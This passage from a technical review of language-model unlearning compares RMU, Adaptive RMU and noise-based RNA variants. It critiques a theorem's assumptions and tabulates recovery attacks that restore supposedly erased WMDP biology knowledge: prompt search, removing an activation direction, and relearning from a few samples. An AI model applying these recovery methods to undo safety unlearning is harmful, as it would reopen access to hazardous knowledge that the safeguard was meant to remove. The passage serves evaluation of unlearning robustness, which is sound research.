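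A test on news articles fits this explanation. RMU with $c = 150$ had damaged a Llama-2-7B model's knowledge of both the articles it was meant to forget and those it was meant to keep. Adding noise with $\nu = 0.003$ raised the score for forgotten articles from 13.7 to 53.9 and the score for retained articles from 18.0 to 51.0. The noise seems to have undone much of the unlearning. Comparing RNA with simply lowering the learning rate or $c$, at equal WMDP accuracy, would show whether RNA does anything that weaker training does not.

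The paper also offers a theorem. It estimates the probability that a forget-set word no longer increases the model's loss as

$$P \approx \frac{\arctan s}{\pi}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\nu/\eta}\,\big(1 + \|g'\|/\|g\|\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance the word causes, and $g$ and $g'$ are the loss gradients without and with the word. This probability never exceeds one half. It approaches one half when the noise is so large that chance determines whether the loss rises or falls, which is a weak form of protection.

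The derivation also assumes that the finished model's activations contain fresh random noise, but RNA adds noise only during training. It also assumes that the noise is small. With 4,096 coordinates and RMU's $\nu = 0.03$ as the variance, the noise vector has a length of about 11, longer than a typical activation at layer 7. If the code treats $\nu$ as a standard deviation instead, the length is about 1.9. The experiments therefore support RNA better than the theorem does.

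RNA does not prevent the forgotten knowledge from being recovered. Models trained with it generally relearned faster, both from forget-set samples and from Wikitext. Removing the added direction recovered slightly less biology accuracy (58.8% to 59.8% across the three methods), but still most of what the models had lost.

### Comparisons with other unlearning methods

The same paper compares these three methods with six versions of preference optimisation, a family that includes NPO and trains directly on the model's output probabilities. Those six scored between 24.9% and 43.2% on MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", and even Adaptive RMU scored 43.3%. Removing a direction restored their biology accuracy to between 55.1% and 62.4%, slightly less than for the RMU variants, so shallow hiding evidently affects other unlearning methods too.

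Both papers that ran recovery attacks on the variants share a lead author, who also introduced Adaptive RMU. The outside re-tests of Adaptive RMU described earlier measured forgetting and general knowledge, so they are not an independent check on these recovery results. But the relearning score for RMU below comes from another group, Fan and colleagues.

The table's first three results columns give WMDP-Bio accuracy after an attack, compared with about 64% for the original model. The last column gives MMLU accuracy with "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option, compared with 59.8% for the original model. "Not tested" means neither *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* nor *Beyond Forgetting* reports a result.

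| Variant on Zephyr-7B | Prompt search | Direction removed | Relearning | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, layer 7 | 30.9 | 64.0 | 61 after 20 samples | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU, layer 7 | 43.9 | 64.8 | Curves only | 43.3 |
| Adaptive RMU, deeper layers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Added random vector, layer 7 | 30.1 and 37.0 | 61.9 and 62.8 | 59.0 after 5 samples | 48.8 |
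| Added concept vector, layer 7 | 26.3 to 41.4 | 62.5 to 63.8 | 25.3 to 44.8 after 5 samples | Not tested |
| RMU with RNA | 42.8 | 59.4 | Curves only | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU with RNA | 34.6 | 58.8 | Curves only | 56.6 |
| Added random vector with RNA | 37.6 | 59.8 | Curves only | 56.4 |
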